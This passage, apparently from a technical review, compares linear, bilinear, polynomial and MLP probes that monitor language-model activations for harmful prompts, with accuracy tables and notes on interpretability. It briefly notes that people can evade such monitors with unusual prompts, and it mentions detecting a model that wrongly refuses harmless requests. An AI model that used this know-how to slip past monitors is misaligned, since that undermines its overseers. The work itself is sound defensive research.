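Take the hidden unit $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ again, and suppose that the two activations are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The density at zero is then about 0.22, and the best quadratic is approximately

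$$-0.02 + 0.24(z_1 + z_2) + 0.11(z_1 + z_2)^2$$

| Activations | Hidden unit | Best quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.02 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.90 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1.69 |
| (−3, −3) | 0 | 2.50 |
| (10, 10) | 19 | 48.7 |

The quadratic explains about 88% of the variance in the unit's output. It is reasonably accurate for typical activations but badly wrong for extreme ones, partly because it rises for large negative inputs, where ReLU stays at zero. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, since people trying to evade it have an incentive to write unusual prompts.

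The fit is better for a unit whose sum averages zero. The linear part explains about 73% of the variance and the squared part another 23%, for a total of nearly 97%. Adding terms up to degree 4 raises the total to about 99%. The fit for a probe with many hidden units can be better or worse, depending on which of the units' contributions cancel.

Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a one-layer ReLU network they had trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The quadratic explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial images. These images were drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit, with the same means and covariances as the real images.

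The exact solution for the mixture was too large to compute because it needs a covariance matrix of the products of pixels. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 such products, so the matrix has nearly 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the solution for a single standard Gaussian and adjusted it by gradient descent. The formula for $M$ avoids this matrix, but only when a single Gaussian describes the inputs. If harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters of activations, the polynomial would need a similar adjustment.

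They also checked whether the approximation had found features that the network used. They took the image directions that mattered most to the *linear* approximation and removed them from every test image. Removing four directions brought the original network's accuracy below 50%, and removing ten brought it close to random guessing, although people could still read the digits. This is good evidence for the linear weights, but it doesn't test the weights on pairs of pixels, which are what an operator would want from a quadratic.

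Even a polynomial that explains 95% of the variance in the MLP's logit may not be enough to explain a probe's decision. If the logit has a standard deviation of 5 across prompts, the unexplained 5% of the variance means a typical error of about 1.1 logits. An error that size could reverse a borderline decision, and it is over 200 times the share of a leading pair in the Gemma demonstration. The operator can compute the error on any prompt by subtracting the polynomial's score from the MLP's, and treat the explanation as unreliable when the error is large. The operator could remove the error by replacing the MLP with the polynomial, but would then have to measure the new probe's accuracy from scratch.

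Belrose and Rigg did not try activation probes, and it is hard to guess how well the Gaussian assumption would hold for them. Individual neurons in large language models often have very heavy-tailed activations, but the formula depends on the hidden units' sums, which combine thousands of neurons and may be closer to Gaussian than any single neuron. Where the assumption is too restrictive, Belrose and Rigg recommend fine-tuning the polynomial on real samples.

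Morala and colleagues' NN2Poly method uses Taylor expansions instead. A Taylor expansion matches a function's value and derivatives at one point, rather than minimising the average error over many inputs. NN2Poly expands the activation function in each hidden unit and combines the results layer by layer, so it can handle deeper networks. But it needs a smooth activation function such as tanh. ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero, and everywhere else its expansion is a straight line with no interactions. The expansion also gets less accurate as a unit's sum moves away from the chosen point, so the method works best on networks trained to keep their weights small.

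### Explaining a quadratic by directions

Pearce and colleagues build the network so that no approximation is necessary. Their bilinear layers multiply two weighted sums together, which makes each output a quadratic function of the inputs. For any output, they find the eigenvectors $e_i$ of the symmetric matrix of pair weights and write the score as

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot z)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a direction in the input space, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ determines how strongly it raises or lowers the score. A degree-2 polynomial has no interactions when its coordinates are rotated to these directions, so a probe of rank 64 needs at most 64 terms.

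Pearce and colleagues displayed the leading directions for MNIST as images, which were fairly easy to recognise. For the digit 5, the two most important positive directions detected the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter, and keeping a handful of directions per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading directions were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

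The directions could also reveal a badly trained classifier. Without regularisation, some of them concentrated on stray pixels at the edges of the image. Adding random noise to the training images produced directions that looked more like digits. An operator would like to be able to find spurious cues in a probe the same way, by inspecting only its weights.

Pearce and colleagues' example closest to a probe is a binary classifier that has to output "true" if an image closely resembles either one particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that image. After training a bilinear network on this task, they found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest near zero. Its eigenvector supplies the weights for a sum that measures the required similarity. The sum is large and positive for images like the handwritten 1 and large and negative for images like its negative, so squaring it makes the score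 high for both.

The directions of an activation probe would be harder to interpret, because each is a list of 5,376 numbers, which a person can't recognize by sight as they could a pen stroke. The operator would have to find out which prompts produce large values along each direction, but only once per probe, since the directions don't change from prompt to prompt. Testing whether five or ten directions are enough to reproduce the probe's decisions would take minutes and would show whether this work is worth doing.

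### Probes with very few products

A quadratic probe can also use much lower ranks. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, train probes with the score

$$f(z) = w_0 + w \cdot z + \sum_{r=1}^{R} (u_r \cdot z)(v_r \cdot z)$$

where $u_r$ and $v_r$ are weight vectors and $R$ is between 1 and 16. A product of two weighted sums is a difference of two squares, so a probe with $R$ products has at most $2R$ directions to interpret. With 4,096 neurons, the version with one product has 12,289 parameters and took 1.5 seconds to train, compared with 4,097 parameters and 0.7 seconds for a linear probe.

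Zhu and Khalili designed these probes to steer a language model's behaviour by changing its activations. A probe that steers well isn't necessarily an accurate monitor, but they also measured how well the probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

| Probe | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.9% | 0.997 |
| Quadratic, 1 product | 88.9% | 0.992 |
| Quadratic, 2 products | 91.7% | 0.980 |
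| Quadratic, 4 products | 94.7% | 0.996 |

The quadratic probe with four products was the most accurate, but the linear probe had the highest AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. So the products made little difference on this task.

Their theory gives a useful idea of when products should help. If the activations on harmful and harmless prompts each follow a Gaussian distribution, the best possible classifier is linear when the two distributions have the same covariances and quadratic when they don't. Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 always have mean 0 and variance 1, but have a correlation of 0.5 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. The best logit is then

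$$0.67\,z_1z_2 - 0.17\,(z_1^2 + z_2^2)$$

plus a constant. Neither neuron is higher on average for harmful prompts, so a linear probe could learn almost nothing from them. The positive weight on the pair has a clear meaning here, which is that the two neurons tend to rise and fall together on harmful prompts.

### Products of readable features

Few people would understand "neurons 1 and 2 rise and fall together" as a reason for blocking a request. Oldfield and colleagues suggest applying a polynomial to the features of a sparse autoencoder, which people can often name. Only features that are active on a prompt contribute to the polynomial's products, so 50 active features would leave 1,225 pairs to consider instead of 14.4 million. One of those pairs might be "explosives" and "a request for instructions".

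The nearest experimental evidence comes from *PolySAE*, by Koromilas, Demou and colleagues. A standard sparse autoencoder only adds up the directions of single features. *PolySAE* also includes terms for pairs and triples of features, so that "star" and "coffee" can jointly produce "Starbucks" without a separate feature for it. Across four language models, this improved the F1 of probes on the features by about 8% on average, while reconstruction error stayed similar. The interaction weights had almost no correlation with how often the features occurred together (0.06).

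That last result suggests that features combine in ways their frequencies don't explain. But the polynomial in PolySAE is part of the autoencoder, not the probe, so we can't infer from the 8% improvement how accurate a polynomial probe on features would be.

An autoencoder also adds a lot of computation. One with 65,536 features would need about 350 million multiply-adds to encode one activation vector from Gemma 3, roughly 250 times as many as the MLP probe. An operator could avoid most of this by monitoring traffic with a probe that needs less computation and running the autoencoder only on flagged prompts, but the explanation would then describe a different probe from the one that flagged the prompt.

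### Accuracy on harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues compare polynomial and MLP probes most directly. They trained both on WildGuardMix in matching sizes and tuned each one's settings. The table gives the results at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B. F1 combines precision, the proportion of flags that are correct, with recall, the proportion of harmful prompts that the probe flags.

| Probe | Test F1 | Parameters |
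|---|---|---|
| Linear | 86.86 | 5,377 |
| Bilinear | 87.82 | 344,129 |
| MLP | 88.20 | 1,382,147 |
| TPC, degree 5 | 88.50 | 1,381,889 |

The polynomial form did not reduce accuracy here. The TPC beats the MLP by 0.3 points, but on a test set of 1,700 prompts that is only around half a dozen decisions, too few to mean much. The TPC beats the linear probe by 1.64 points, with 257 times as many parameters. The bilinear probe, which has 64 squared weighted sums and no linear term, gets more than half of that improvement with a quarter of the TPC's parameters.

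Oldfield and colleagues find similar results across four language models when they use separate validation prompts to choose the better of two layers for each probe.

| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | **84.78** |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| TPC, degree 5 | **88.86** | **85.57** | **88.05** | 84.48 |

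The TPC beats the MLP on all four models, by 0.09 to 0.71 points. On Llama the bilinear probe beats both, and on Gemma it is 0.07 points behind the TPC. On Qwen the linear probe is within 0.04 points of the TPC and slightly ahead of the MLP, so an operator would gain almost nothing from a nonlinear probe there.

The decisions of a bilinear probe, which combines neurons only in pairs, are much easier to attribute than those of a degree-5 TPC, which also combines them in sets of five. Choosing the bilinear probe would lower performance by 0.92 points on gpt-oss and 0.70 on Qwen, and would not lower it on Llama.

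The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of probe. On Gemma 3, moving a linear probe from layer 40 to layer 32 raises its F1 from 86.86 to 88.03, which closes most of the gap with the TPC at layer 40. Of the six layers of Llama 3.2 3B that Oldfield and colleagues tried, layer 12 gave the best validation results for both kinds of probe. At that layer, the TPC scored only 0.16 points higher than the linear probe on the test set, compared with 1.24 at layer 16. An operator should probably try other layers before giving up the simplicity of a linear probe.

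Some of what the nonlinear probes learn also does not generalize to new prompts. On Qwen, the TPC beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on the validation prompts, which came from the same collection as the training data, but by only 0.04 on the test set. Every probe in the comparison dropped by around 10 points or more from validation to test, far more than the differences between kinds of probe.

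### Accuracy on other datasets

The differences were larger when Oldfield and colleagues applied probes trained on WildGuardMix to three other collections without retraining. They compared the linear probe and the TPC with an early-exit MLP, a deeper network that can give an answer after each layer. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a probe can't raise false alarms on it.

| | Linear | Early-exit MLP | TPC, degree 5 |
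|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, F1 | 46.3 | 53.0 | 57.7 |
| ToxicChat, harmless prompts flagged | 12.5% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI moderation, F1 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| OpenAI moderation, harmless prompts flagged | 32.6% | 34.5% | 32.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful prompts missed (of 200) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On ToxicChat, the TPC flagged about a third fewer harmless prompts than the linear probe and caught slightly more of the toxic ones. This is a bigger practical benefit than any in the WildGuardMix results. But more than half of the prompts it flagged were ones the dataset labels as harmless.

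Many of those errors are disputable. For example, both nonlinear probes flag "cook me up an interesting love story where the girl dies", which is labeled harmless in ToxicChat. Oldfield and colleagues attribute the low precision mainly to differences between the datasets in what counts as harmful. A probe could therefore do better on ToxicChat partly because its threshold happens to suit that dataset's labels.

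The comparison across datasets leaves out the ordinary MLP and the bilinear probe, so it can't show whether the TPC generalises better than either. It also uses only one layer of one language model.

All of these results use averaged activations on prompts and a fixed probability threshold of 0.5. They don't cover attention probes or harmful responses from the language model. Many WildGuardMix prompts were written to evade safety measures, but not these probes in particular. F1 also weights false alarms and missed attacks equally, whereas someone running a probe on live traffic may need an extremely low false alarm rate. Any of these differences could change how the probes rank.

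The training set is also unusually large. Oldfield and colleagues expect that both TPCs and nonlinear MLPs would need stronger regularisation with less data. An operator who wants to detect a new kind of misuse may have only a few hundred examples, and a linear probe has far fewer weights to fit to them.

### Compute and training

A degree-5 TPC needs about as many multiply-adds per prompt as an MLP probe of the same size. Oldfield and colleagues timed the TPC against the early-exit MLP on a GPU. The MLP was faster for very small batches. For medium and large batches, the two took about the same time at half precision, and the TPC was faster at full precision. A company that screens heavy traffic can usually fill large batches, so the TPC's slower speed on very small batches would matter mainly to small operators.

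Running the TPC as a cascade reduces the computation much further. With suitable cutoffs, the cascade often matched the full polynomial's F1 while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

A TPC takes longer to train than an MLP. Its four nonlinear terms are trained one after another, each with 50 passes through the data, while an MLP gets 50 passes in total. The extra time is small for a probe with 1.4 million parameters.

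Adding degrees eventually stops helping. When Oldfield and colleagues trained up to degree 10 on Gemma 3, the scores levelled off, and in other experiments an extra degree sometimes made the classifier worse. The same was true of extra layers in the MLPs. Ranks from 32 to 256 gave similar results, but rank-1 probes often did no better than a linear probe.

Without compression, even a degree-2 probe is slow to train. Lee and Kondor trained an unrestricted quadratic probe on Pythia, a family of small open language models, to tell singular words from plural ones. With 512 neurons, the probe took 44 minutes to train, compared with 38 seconds for a linear probe, and was no more accurate. With 768 neurons, training didn't finish within their computing budget.

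### When interactions matter more

A linear probe can read almost directly whether a word is singular or plural. Lee and Kondor also tested whether a subject and verb agree in number, which depends on both words. If $a$ for the subject and $b$ for the verb are each 1 for plural and −1 for singular, the product $ab$ is 1 when the words agree and −1 when they don't, and no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can separate the two cases.

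They first trained 30 linear probes to detect grammatical properties of individual words, such as number and tense. Applying these to a subject and a verb gave 60 scores, which a second classifier used to predict whether the two words agreed. The subject and verb always came from different sentences, so the classifier couldn't use other clues from a shared sentence. The table gives the AUROC for three sizes of Pythia.

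| Classifier | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on 60 scores | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Rank-1 quadratic, on 60 scores | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |
| Full quadratic, on 60 scores | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Linear, on raw activations | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Bilinear, on raw activations | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.723 |

A rank-1 quadratic, which uses a single product of weighted sums, beats the linear classifier by 16.8 to 20.0 points. That is more than ten times the largest difference between the TPC and the linear probe in the four-model WildGuardMix comparison. Compressing the full quadratic to rank 1 saves memory and here also improves accuracy, because the full version overfits. It separates the training examples almost perfectly but has to learn 1,830 weights on single scores and products from 4,000 examples.

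This case favours polynomials, since Lee and Kondor chose a task that is quadratic by construction and supplied the scores that had to interact. When the classifiers used raw activations instead, the bilinear version was only 3 to 9 points better than the linear one, so finding the relevant features among hundreds of neurons was evidently harder than multiplying them.

The experiment did not include an MLP for comparison, although a small one could closely approximate the same product. In a separate Pythia test on other grammatical combinations, Lee and Kondor found an average AUROC of 0.985 for a rank-1 quadratic, 0.969 for a linear probe and 0.848 for an MLP with a matching number of parameters. The MLP's results varied widely between runs, so its low average probably reflects unstable training more than a limit on what an MLP can learn.

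One of their tasks, much closer to what an operator monitors, was to find conversations in which the language model either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. If $r = 1$ means a risky request and $q = 1$ means a refusal, the response is wrong exactly when $r$ and $q$ differ, which again takes a product to detect. Given only risk and refusal scores, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.906 and a rank-1 quadratic reached 0.976.

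An operator can easily read that classifier's explanation because the classifier has only one product, of two named inputs. Each input is the output of a linear probe, so expanding the product would also give exact shares for pairs of neurons. But there would be millions of these shares, and they would be far less informative than the statement that the request was risky and the model didn't refuse.
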